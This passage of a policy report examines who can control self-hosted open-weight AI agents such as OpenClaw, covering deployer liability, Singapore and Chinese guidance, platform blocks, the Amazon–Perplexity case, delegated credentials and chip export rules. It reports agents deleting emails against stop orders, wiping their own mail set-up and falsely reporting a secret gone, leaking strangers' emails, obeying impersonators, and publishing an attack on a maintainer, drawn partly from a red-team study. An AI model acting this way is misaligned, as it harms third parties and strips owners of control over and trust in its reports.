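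Public weights divide these choices among several parties, so Buytaert would divide the duties too. Model developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, repositories for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety in the United States, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

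Buytaert openly favours open weights but makes one exception. A government could block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In such a case, the release might be the last moment when anyone had real control.

The scheme fits companies better than homes. It assumes that a product builder sets the permissions and someone else uses the product. The decorator whose agent moved the tax records filled both roles, misused nothing, and may never have seen the settings that mattered. By Buytaert's own principle, some of the responsibility belongs to OpenClaw's maintainers, who chose to let commands run without approval by default. Holding the deployer responsible for the rest is fair only if they could have known what the agent was doing and stopped it. Enforcing that responsibility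 also requires being able to find the deployer.

### What Singapore advises

IMDA's guide from May applies Singapore's general framework for AI agents to OpenClaw. It draws on the experience of two government technology agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. There is no penalty for ignoring its advice, and IMDA expects stronger precautions from businesses than from people experimenting at home. The guide doesn't specify which measures a household could manage, so the last column below is an estimate for someone like the decorator.

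| Measure | What IMDA advises | Could a private individual do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Give the agent accounts and passwords that exist only for its work, and replace them regularly | Yes, with some effort |
| Least access | Use a dedicated computer or cloud machine, no administrator rights, and only the files the job needs | Mostly; a second computer costs money, but sharing a single folder doesn't |
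| Approval for irreversible acts | Have a person approve payments, deletions of important data and messages sent for an organisation | Yes, but work stops while the person is asleep |
| Limits the agent can't change | Run the off switch, network rules and logging on a separate system | Only in part |
| Logs | Record every action and keep the records after a restart | Yes, though few people will read them |
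| No long unsupervised runs | Watch the agent or limit its running time, especially if it can run commands | Yes, by giving up much of what the agent is for |

Separate accounts and limited access offer a home user the most protection for the least work. The decorator could create a new mailbox, forward supplier invoices to it, and let the agent read only that. Some people have gone further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* reports that the Chinese shopping site Tmall sold 40% more computers in March as people bought dedicated machines for their agents. Even a separate machine doesn't guarantee protection, since IMDA warns that ordinary virtual machines and containers may not isolate an agent well enough on their own.

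IMDA wants software to enforce approvals wherever possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" a written instruction. It also suggests a test anyone can carry out, which is to ask the agent to clean up a folder and check that it pauses, shows what it would delete and waits for an answer. A home user who picks OpenClaw's "ask" mode can get much of this protection without building anything.

Keeping limits out of the agent's reach is harder. IMDA recommends sending all the agent's outside traffic through a separate program that decides which services it may contact. That program can also insert the real passwords, so the agent never holds them. A company's security team can build this, but few decorators could. Read-only access is a simpler substitute, if the mail service or bank offers it, and it works because the agent can't change a permission that another company enforces.

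The advice against long unsupervised runs conflicts with the reason many people install OpenClaw. IMDA accepts that low-risk jobs can be fully automatic, but tells individuals to keep the agent away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. Having an agent sort invoices overnight on a computer that holds tax records doesn't fit either piece of advice well.

### Agents that obeyed other people

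Deployers can follow some of this advice and still lose control of an agent to somebody else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The six agents had their own email accounts and isolated virtual machines, two of the precautions IMDA later recommended. But they had unrestricted command access and could rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

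In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent, Ash, to keep a password secret and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher had twice approved a more drastic solution, Ash wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner found out only afterwards and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

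Another researcher told Ash that a deadline was close and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash handed over the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine. A different agent refused to reveal a US social security number contained in an email but disclosed it when somebody asked for the whole email.

Impersonation caused the most serious loss of control. When an outsider switched to the owner's display name in a chat where Ash already knew the outsider, Ash noticed that the account was still the outsider's. The same trick worked in a new private chat, where Ash deleted the files holding its memory and instructions and accepted a new administrator. Approval rules therefore protect a deployer only if the harness checks who is giving the approval.

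Owners also had trouble knowing what their agents were doing. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. At the price AISI paid for Claude Opus, that would cost about five cents, so no one would have noticed it on a bill. When someone asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end point and reported that the set-up was complete.

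An agent was easier to stop once its owner was paying attention. One researcher spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave its chat server, and a single message from the owner settled it. In an earlier incident, an owner shut down one of two agents because he or she thought they were caught in an endless loop, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues chose these cases to show that such failures can happen, and they don't estimate how often. The agents also resisted some attacks, including repeated requests to forge an email's sender and more than 14 variations on a fake administrator command. Because humans started most of the agents' actions and scheduled jobs often failed to run, the study is better evidence about agents that strangers can talk to than about agents working unattended.

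The paper leaves open who was at fault for the wiped email set-up: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner, the harness developers or the model provider. It suggests that the harness developers might be to blame for giving Ash unrestricted command access, but it also describes that access as one of the lab's choices. Under Buytaert's principle, most of the responsibility falls on the owners, who were specialists and knew they were taking a risk, and on the researcher who pushed for the deletion. A home user who had accepted OpenClaw's defaults would have a better excuse.

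### An instruction that disappeared

Even an expert can lose control of an agent. Summer Yue is Meta's director of alignment, the field of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account with a description of her screenshots.

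The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. She said compaction lost her instruction. The screenshots show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on, and she ran to the computer to stop it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

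Yue knew what was happening within minutes, and nobody had to look for her because she published the story herself. But she said she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Her last message was "STOP OPENCLAW", which is now one of the harness's stop phrases. If this had happened while she was asleep, the agent would presumably have continued until it ran out of old emails.

Before the incident, Yue had tried to make the agent more cautious by deleting every instruction she could find that told it to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She wondered whether she had missed one. Her explanation of the failure is plausible, but it rests on her own diagnosis rather than a published log.

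A written request to wait is only part of the text the model reads, so the harness can drop it when shortening that text. A rule in the Gateway's settings stays in force however long the conversation gets. The mail service could also have prevented the deletions by giving the agent read-only access. Yue had control in Buytaert's sense, because she could have set up either protection. But she had tested her instruction, so she had good reason to think it would work, and most deployers know far less than she does about how agents fail.

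### An attack from an unknown owner

Also in February, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice. Willison concluded at the time that the account was an OpenClaw agent.

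Shambaugh investigated in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The account's activity data showed that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. Such regular activity was likely the work of software, but it doesn't show whether a person had ordered the attack.

The deployer later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published, and described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software with little supervision. The agent kept a public blog so that the deployer could check on it without receiving messages. When it asked how to answer a comment, the deployer usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

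Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. These are informed guesses, since nobody can verify the deployer and nobody outside has the agent's full logs. The agent's personality file included instructions not to "stand down" and to champion free speech. The deployer couldn't say when those lines had appeared. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, so the agent may have written some of them itself.

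Whichever explanation is right, the deployer could have prevented or limited the harm. Requiring approval for public posts would have kept the attack as an unpublished draft. The deployer also heard about the angry reaction, told the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the post went up. The agent's account went quiet only after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown.

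The main problem was finding the deployer. Shambaugh had asked the deployer to come forward, and readers of his account still know only what that person chose to reveal. The deployer had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent ran on an open-source harness, and a deployer can be this hard to trace without using open-weight models, although self-hosting a model would have left even fewer companies with any record.

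The deployer had taken two of the precautions IMDA recommends by running the agent on an isolated machine and giving it its own accounts. Those measures protected the deployer's personal data but not Shambaugh, and the separate accounts helped hide who was responsible. IMDA also asks deployers to make every action attributable, but if the log is private, a victim who doesn't know who the deployer is can't ask for it.

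### Who can be pursued

An injured person can't sue the agent itself because it has no legal personality, as Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, notes in *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Ma compares an OpenClaw user to someone who appoints a human agent: the user sets the goal, and the agent chooses the method, then sends emails and makes transactions in the user's name. That makes the deployer the obvious person to sue. But Ma cites no court ruling on such a case, and the comparison is weaker when an agent exceeds its authority, as the one that attacked Shambaugh may have done. The organisations behind the harness and the model are easier to find than an anonymous deployer, but they are further from the decision that caused the harm, and Shapira and colleagues treat their responsibility as unsettled. A claim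 against the deployer can't get far without a name, so Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners as well as rules on liability.

### What governments have told deployers to do

China has gone furthest in restricting who may run OpenClaw, and its strictest measures apply to state employees. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several were told to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Reuters separately confirmed the warnings. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban on private use.

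A restriction like this is comparatively easy to enforce because a bank knows who its employees are, owns their computers and can inspect those computers. Private employers have the same powers. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Steinberger as saying that people might get fired for using it at some American companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones.

People outside those workplaces mostly received advice. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance. China's cyber emergency team wrote a guide for ordinary users, cloud providers, developers and companies. Meanwhile, some city governments were offering free computing credits and cash rewards to businesses built on OpenClaw.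 The Council on Foreign Relations cites a count of 85,000 active installations in China in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States. Inspecting that many private computers would be very different from inspecting a bank's.

In May, three Chinese authorities issued national guidelines on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) announced on the government's website. An official of the internet regulator said the reasons for the guidelines included privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, according to an interview translated by Sinocism. The guidelines, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Under the guidelines, users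 must keep the final say and agents must not exceed the authority they are given.

That division is close to what IMDA recommends, but someone has to put it into effect. Tencent can build it into the agents it offers through its WeChat app. In a self-hosted copy of OpenClaw, only the user can guarantee that the user has the final say. The user may have given that up by accepting a default or, like the owner of MJ Rathbun, by telling the agent not to ask.

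The guidelines also vary by use. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents are allowed and can require registration, testing and recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting, industry self-regulation and the rules of online platforms. An agent that sorts a decorator's invoices would presumably fall into this lighter category.

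Singapore's guide imposes no duties on home users either. In the United States, the standards agency NIST announced an initiative in February that prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security. Shapira and colleagues welcome the initiative as relevant to the failures they found. Such standards could help a mail or code-hosting service recognise an agent and connect it to an owner, even when a regulator cannot see what runs on the owner's computer.

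## What can model repositories and online services refuse?

A self-hosted agent still depends on other people's websites. Its deployer usually downloads the weights and the harness from a repository such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Alibaba's ModelScope. To do anything beyond the deployer's own computer, the agent needs services such as email, chat, shops and banks. Repositories can refuse to distribute a model or a program, and services can refuse particular actions or close the account the agent uses.

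### Repositories and their copies

A repository's operators can see who uploaded a file, how the uploader described it and how often people download it, but not which harness a downloaded model runs in or whether anyone supervises it. A rule against autonomous agents would also be hard to apply to weights, because one user can run a file as a chatbot and another can run the same file as an agent that works overnight.

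Repositories can restrict downloads without deleting anything. Hugging Face lets publishers "gate" a model, which requires people to log in and request access before downloading it. Tse and colleagues suggest controlled downloads for approved users as one alternative to unrestricted release. These restrictions stop being effective once someone with access uploads a copy elsewhere.

Deletion has the same weakness. Triangle104, a repackaging account, had published 11% of the compressed uncensored models that 10a Labs found, and its copies remained after the account was deleted. The researchers don't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner deleted it.

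They still consider the busiest repackaging accounts the tightest bottleneck in the supply, because action against a few of them would affect more copies than pursuing the thousand or so people who remove refusals from models. But such action would also remove many ordinary models, including about a fifth of the busiest account's output.

People can also get models without visiting Hugging Face. Ollama, a program with its own model catalogue, downloads and runs a model with one command. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Someone following the Ollama instructions might never notice that Hugging Face had deleted the model.

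GitHub can see more of what people intend, because an application's code and description often reveal its purpose. 10a Labs estimates that 411 of the applications are malicious by design, including some that generate malware. The other three-quarters could serve good or bad purposes. GitHub's rules forbid using the site to support unlawful attacks but allow security research that others could misuse, so GitHub would find it difficult to ban many of these applications, and harder still to ban a general-purpose harness such as OpenClaw.

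### What a service sees

A self-hosted agent usually acts through its owner's account. When the decorator's agent logs in with the mailbox password, its activity looks to the mail service like a customer reading mail at home. The table shows what different services can typically learn and refuse in that situation.

| Service | What it can see | What it can refuse | Ordinary way round |
|---|---|---|---|
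| Messaging | Contacts and timing, plus the text unless encryption hides it | Messages or the whole account | Another chat network |
| Email | Recipients, volume and usually the text | Mail above a sending limit, or logins by outside programs | Another mail provider |
| Code hosting | Public posts, proposed changes and their timing | Posts, changes or the account | A blog or another code host |
| Shops | Pages viewed, orders and some details of the device | Page requests, orders or the account | Another shop, or a browser that looks like the owner's |
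| Payments | Payer, payee and amount | Any single payment | Another card or account, usually after an identity check |

The timing of an account's activity can reveal that an agent runs it, as MJ Rathbun's round-the-clock activity did. But an ordinary timed script can produce the same pattern, and timing doesn't show which model is running or who owns the agent. The matplotlib project could refuse that agent's code, but it had no control over the blog where the attack appeared.

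Payment companies are in the strongest position because they generally know who their customers are and can ask for confirmation on a phone the agent doesn't control. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, argues that blocking transactions and moderating social media can reduce AI risks alongside safeguards in the model. These controls work even if somebody has removed the model's refusals.

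### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

Amazon has tried several ways to refuse shopping agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that around late 2024 Amazon asked Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop using agents in Amazon's shop. Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, complaining that its AI tool Comet didn't disclose when it was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user, while Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and accept the shop's decision on whether to allow them.

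The same month, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had blocked "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live information for its users. Amazon did this in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a site to avoid. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it.

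Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. That ruling gave Amazon reason to expect more help from the courts against Perplexity. In March 2026 a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August.

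The appeals court's reasoning depended on which computer contacted Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's machine. When the customer asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The customer's browser then requests the pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) identifies this as a difference from the Power Ventures case.

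Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without permission, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges concluded that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity accessed its computers, because the customer did. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

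The same reasoning seems to apply even more clearly to an open-weight model running at home, where no outside company sends the agent instructions. The shop can then act only against its own customer. The court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon could presumably close the decorator's account if it noticed the agent.

According to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the ruling covers only hacking law and this set of facts, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against the software company RMG. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers a program for buying tickets quickly and passed their requests through many internet addresses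 so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He suggests that courts may now examine what a software provider does to help its users. Harness maintainers who only publish code would seem safer than a company that actively helps agents avoid blocks, though no court has yet decided such a case.

Amazon has since turned to contract law and technical blocks. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shoppers saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had accepted. Around the same time, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity, also based on contract (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). TechSpot's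 *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently found a way to recognise it. A product with many users probably leaves a recognisable pattern, while a single self-hosted agent working through its owner's browser would be much harder to detect. Blocks like this are therefore likely to catch large companies' agents more reliably than self-hosted ones.

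### WhatsApp and the limits on refusing

On 15 October 2025, Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* explains that the ban applied to providers whose primary service was AI, so a shop with an automated help desk could presumably stay. The policy took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on the interface, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

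In March, Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee, but European regulators took the preliminary view that the fee amounted to the same ban. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that on 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. Meta must maintain that access until the competition investigation ends. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

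A dominant service therefore can't always refuse AI agents, at least in Europe. The order concerns competition, so it doesn't settle whether Meta could refuse a particular agent for being unsafe. Meta's ban also didn't cover self-hosted agents that work through their owners' personal accounts, because it applied to the business interface, which those agents don't use.

### Making agents recognisable

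If a service could tell an agent from its owner, it could limit or block the agent without restricting the owner's account. People have proposed three main tools for this.

The simplest way for a service to recognize an agent is by an identifier, a name that the agent's software adds to every request. The service checks the name against its own rules. Many web crawlers already identify themselves this way, and Amazon's robots.txt block relies on it. But an agent can leave the name out, and another program can copy it.

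A signed request is harder to fake. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from details such as the destination and the time. The service then uses the public key to check the signature. Somebody who copies the agent's name but lacks the secret key will fail the check, and a time limit prevents anyone from reusing an old request. If the agent misbehaves, the service can block its key.

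ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way, according to OpenAI's documentation. The method is harder to use in an open-source harness because the maintainers can't put a shared secret key in code that anyone can read, so each deployer needs a separate key. A service could then recognise the decorator's agent when it came back, but wouldn't know who owned it unless somebody had checked the decorator's identity. A deployer whose key was blocked could create a new one in seconds.

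Delegated credentials address a different problem, which is that an agent with its owner's password can do everything the owner can. They work as follows:

1. The harness sends the deployer to the mail service's own login page.
2. The service lists the permissions the harness wants, such as reading mail, and the deployer approves or refuses them.
3. The service gives the harness a token, a kind of limited key that stands in for the password.
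4. The harness presents the token with each request, and the service checks whether the token permits that action.
5. The deployer or the service can cancel the token at any time, without changing the password.

Large mail and code-hosting services already offer this through a standard called OAuth. If the decorator's agent had held only a read-only token on the night of the invoices, the service would have refused to send the 02:05 email to the supplier, regardless of the model's output.

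A service can use a token to confirm that a program has the owner's permission, but not to check whether a language model controls the program. The owner can also still approve every permission on the list. Many shops offer no suitable token for buying things, so an agent has to operate a browser as a person would. Meta says that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and uses them without seeing them. That may protect the passwords from the agent, but it doesn't let the shop accept or refuse the agent separately from the owner.

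A fuller system would combine these tools. A credential could name the owner, the agent and the permitted task, and the agent could sign each request to prove the credential was its own. A bank could then let the agent pay known suppliers up to £200, and could cancel the agent's access without freezing the decorator's card. NIST's initiative on agents covers these topics, but deployers would still need a reason to take part.

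At present, people who run agents often have a reason not to label them, because an agent that identifies itself to Amazon risks being blocked, while one that looks like an ordinary browser may get through. Services that want honest labels will probably have to give labelled agents something in return, such as permission to place small orders.

### Are platforms the main remaining control?

Tse and colleagues argue that once weights are public, identity checks and monitoring have to move to distribution platforms and deployers, which they call "the main remaining levers". They name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as places where oversight happens. They also propose monitoring publicly hosted derivative models, which repositories are well placed to do. A repository can compare new uploads with known models, warn users about missing safeguards and act against accounts that republish harmful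 models in bulk.

This is a fair account of who still has access after the developer has lost it, but it doesn't show that these parties can exercise much control. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Their framework covers misuse and accidents. They left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, so the framework offers little guidance on how long an agent should run unsupervised.

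Any check at the point of download is weaker because people can get models from many places. If Hugging Face demanded proof of identity, they could use Ollama, ModelScope or a copy from a friend. 10a Labs didn't study ModelScope or Gitee, a Chinese code host, so its figures don't show how many uncensored models are already there. Checks would still put off some casual users, but the people most determined to avoid them would also find it easiest to get models elsewhere.

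Identifying the people who download models would reduce everyone's privacy. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of these are presumably automatic, but identifying the people behind the rest would mean collecting personal details from many ordinary users, including some who chose open weights to keep their work private. The records would show only who had downloaded the model, not what they did with it.

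The burden of identity checks varies more across online services. A bank already knows its customers, but a forum where people write under pseudonyms would have to start asking who they are, and could endanger some of them if the records leaked.

The disputes over Amazon and WhatsApp also show why people worry about giving large platforms this power. Amazon's objections to hidden agents may be sincere, but SiliconANGLE notes that the company could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if software did the shopping. Amazon also has its own agents, and one of them can buy from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Meta kept rival assistants off WhatsApp while offering its own.

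Civil-liberties and open-technology groups backed Perplexity in the appeal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and Mozilla and the open-model research group EleutherAI joined *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential AI from a handful of companies. The commentary is about closed models, but people would be similarly dependent if a few platforms decided whose agents may shop or send messages. Regulators can correct this, though slowly; the Commission's order came about five months after Meta's WhatsApp ban took effect.

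Services are likely to do more good by limiting specific actions than by trying to exclude agents altogether. A read-only token or a bank's request for confirmation works with any model and any harness, so the service doesn't need to know which ones the customer uses. Such limits also leave people free to run an agent at home. But they don't cover anything the agent does on the deployer's own machine. No repository or online service could have refused the command that moved the decorator's tax records, because the command ran only on the decorator's computer.

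## Can computing providers or chips limit what public weights do?

Even an agent that never contacts an online service needs a computer with room for its model. The memory that the weights take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, but compressed copies for home computers commonly use about four. At four bits, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 gigabytes (GB), and a 1.6-trillion-parameter model takes up 800 GB. The table compares some models with a gaming card that has 32 GB of memory and with NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB.

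| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest hardware that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One H100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 202.5 GB | Three H100s |
| Step 5 Preview | 600 billion | 300 GB | Four H100s |
| A model with 1.6 trillion parameters | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | Ten H100s |

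These are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For example, a model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 0.25 MB per token. A history of 100,000 tokens would then take nearly 25 GB, more than the weights of the 35-billion-parameter model. Many newer models need less, but on a home computer with little memory to spare, the harness has to condense a long session sooner. Summer Yue blamed such condensing for her agent losing its instruction to wait.

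A home computer can run a model too big for its graphics card, without a rented server, by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory. The model then runs more slowly, but this matters less for overnight jobs, since one that takes six hours instead of one still finishes by morning. Even so, few homes have 300 GB of memory of any kind.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. That is true of people who run the model themselves, but customers of an inference host need neither the machines nor the expertise. Who can misuse a large model therefore depends largely on whom the hosts accept as customers.

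### What hosts and cloud companies can do

Instead of using an inference host, a deployer can rent a whole machine from a cloud company and run whatever they like on it.

| Power | Inference host | Cloud company renting out a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Has account and payment details, and can ask for more | The same |
| Set terms | Can ban certain uses of its service | Can ban certain uses of its machines |
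| Monitor | Can read prompts, tool requests and answers, unless it has promised not to | Knows running times and data traffic, but normally not what the customer's programs do |
| Cut off | Can close the account at once | Can shut down the machine at once |

An inference host could often guess that an agent works unattended. The prompts from the decorator's OpenClaw agent would include the text of its scheduled jobs and arrive at the same time every night. But the host couldn't tell whether the decorator approved an action, because approval happens on the decorator's computer after the model has answered. Anthropic has the same difficulty when customers use Claude through its API.

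Confidentiality restricts monitoring further. Businesses that handle client records often want a host to promise not to read or keep their prompts. The host can still run an automatic filter that stores nothing. Such a filter might catch a request for malware, but it would do little to detect that no one is supervising an agent.

Competition weakens any ban a host might impose. The German hosting company Hetzner now sells access to open-weight models and, in *Open Weight AI Models*, promotes the service for "automated workflows", among other uses. A host that banned unattended agents would lose some of its heaviest users to companies like Hetzner.

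Hosts may also know too little about their customers to follow a targeted order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. As the sole host, Anthropic could withdraw them completely. If the weights had been public, the department would have needed to reach every host in the world, and people with their own copies would have kept using the models.

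### Rules for rented computing power

Until November 2026, US export rules left a large gap for rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had concluded in 2009 that the rules didn't cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

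The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. These data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them. Data centres already supplying such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

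Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. Operators have to count linked data centres together. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

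Including working memory, one copy of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model might need 16 H100s. A data centre could therefore run more than 40 copies for Chinese companies before it reached the threshold, and each copy can serve many users at once. The Bureau says it aims to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. The rule does much less to limit the running of existing models, and it doesn't require anyone to identify a customer like the decorator.

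Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering a more direct measure, an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, along with trade restrictions on Moonshot. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Liability for hosts would affect OpenClaw users more than the November rule does, since many of them run Chinese models on other companies' machines. But hosts outside the United States could keep selling access.

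### Checking where chips are

Some proposals would build controls into chips. The one closest to becoming law would verify the location of exported chips to catch smuggling.

One method estimates how far away a chip is by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make the reply arrive sooner.

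NVIDIA has built much of what this requires. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), it had privately demonstrated optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) based outside the United States to use its checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of its products for government audits.

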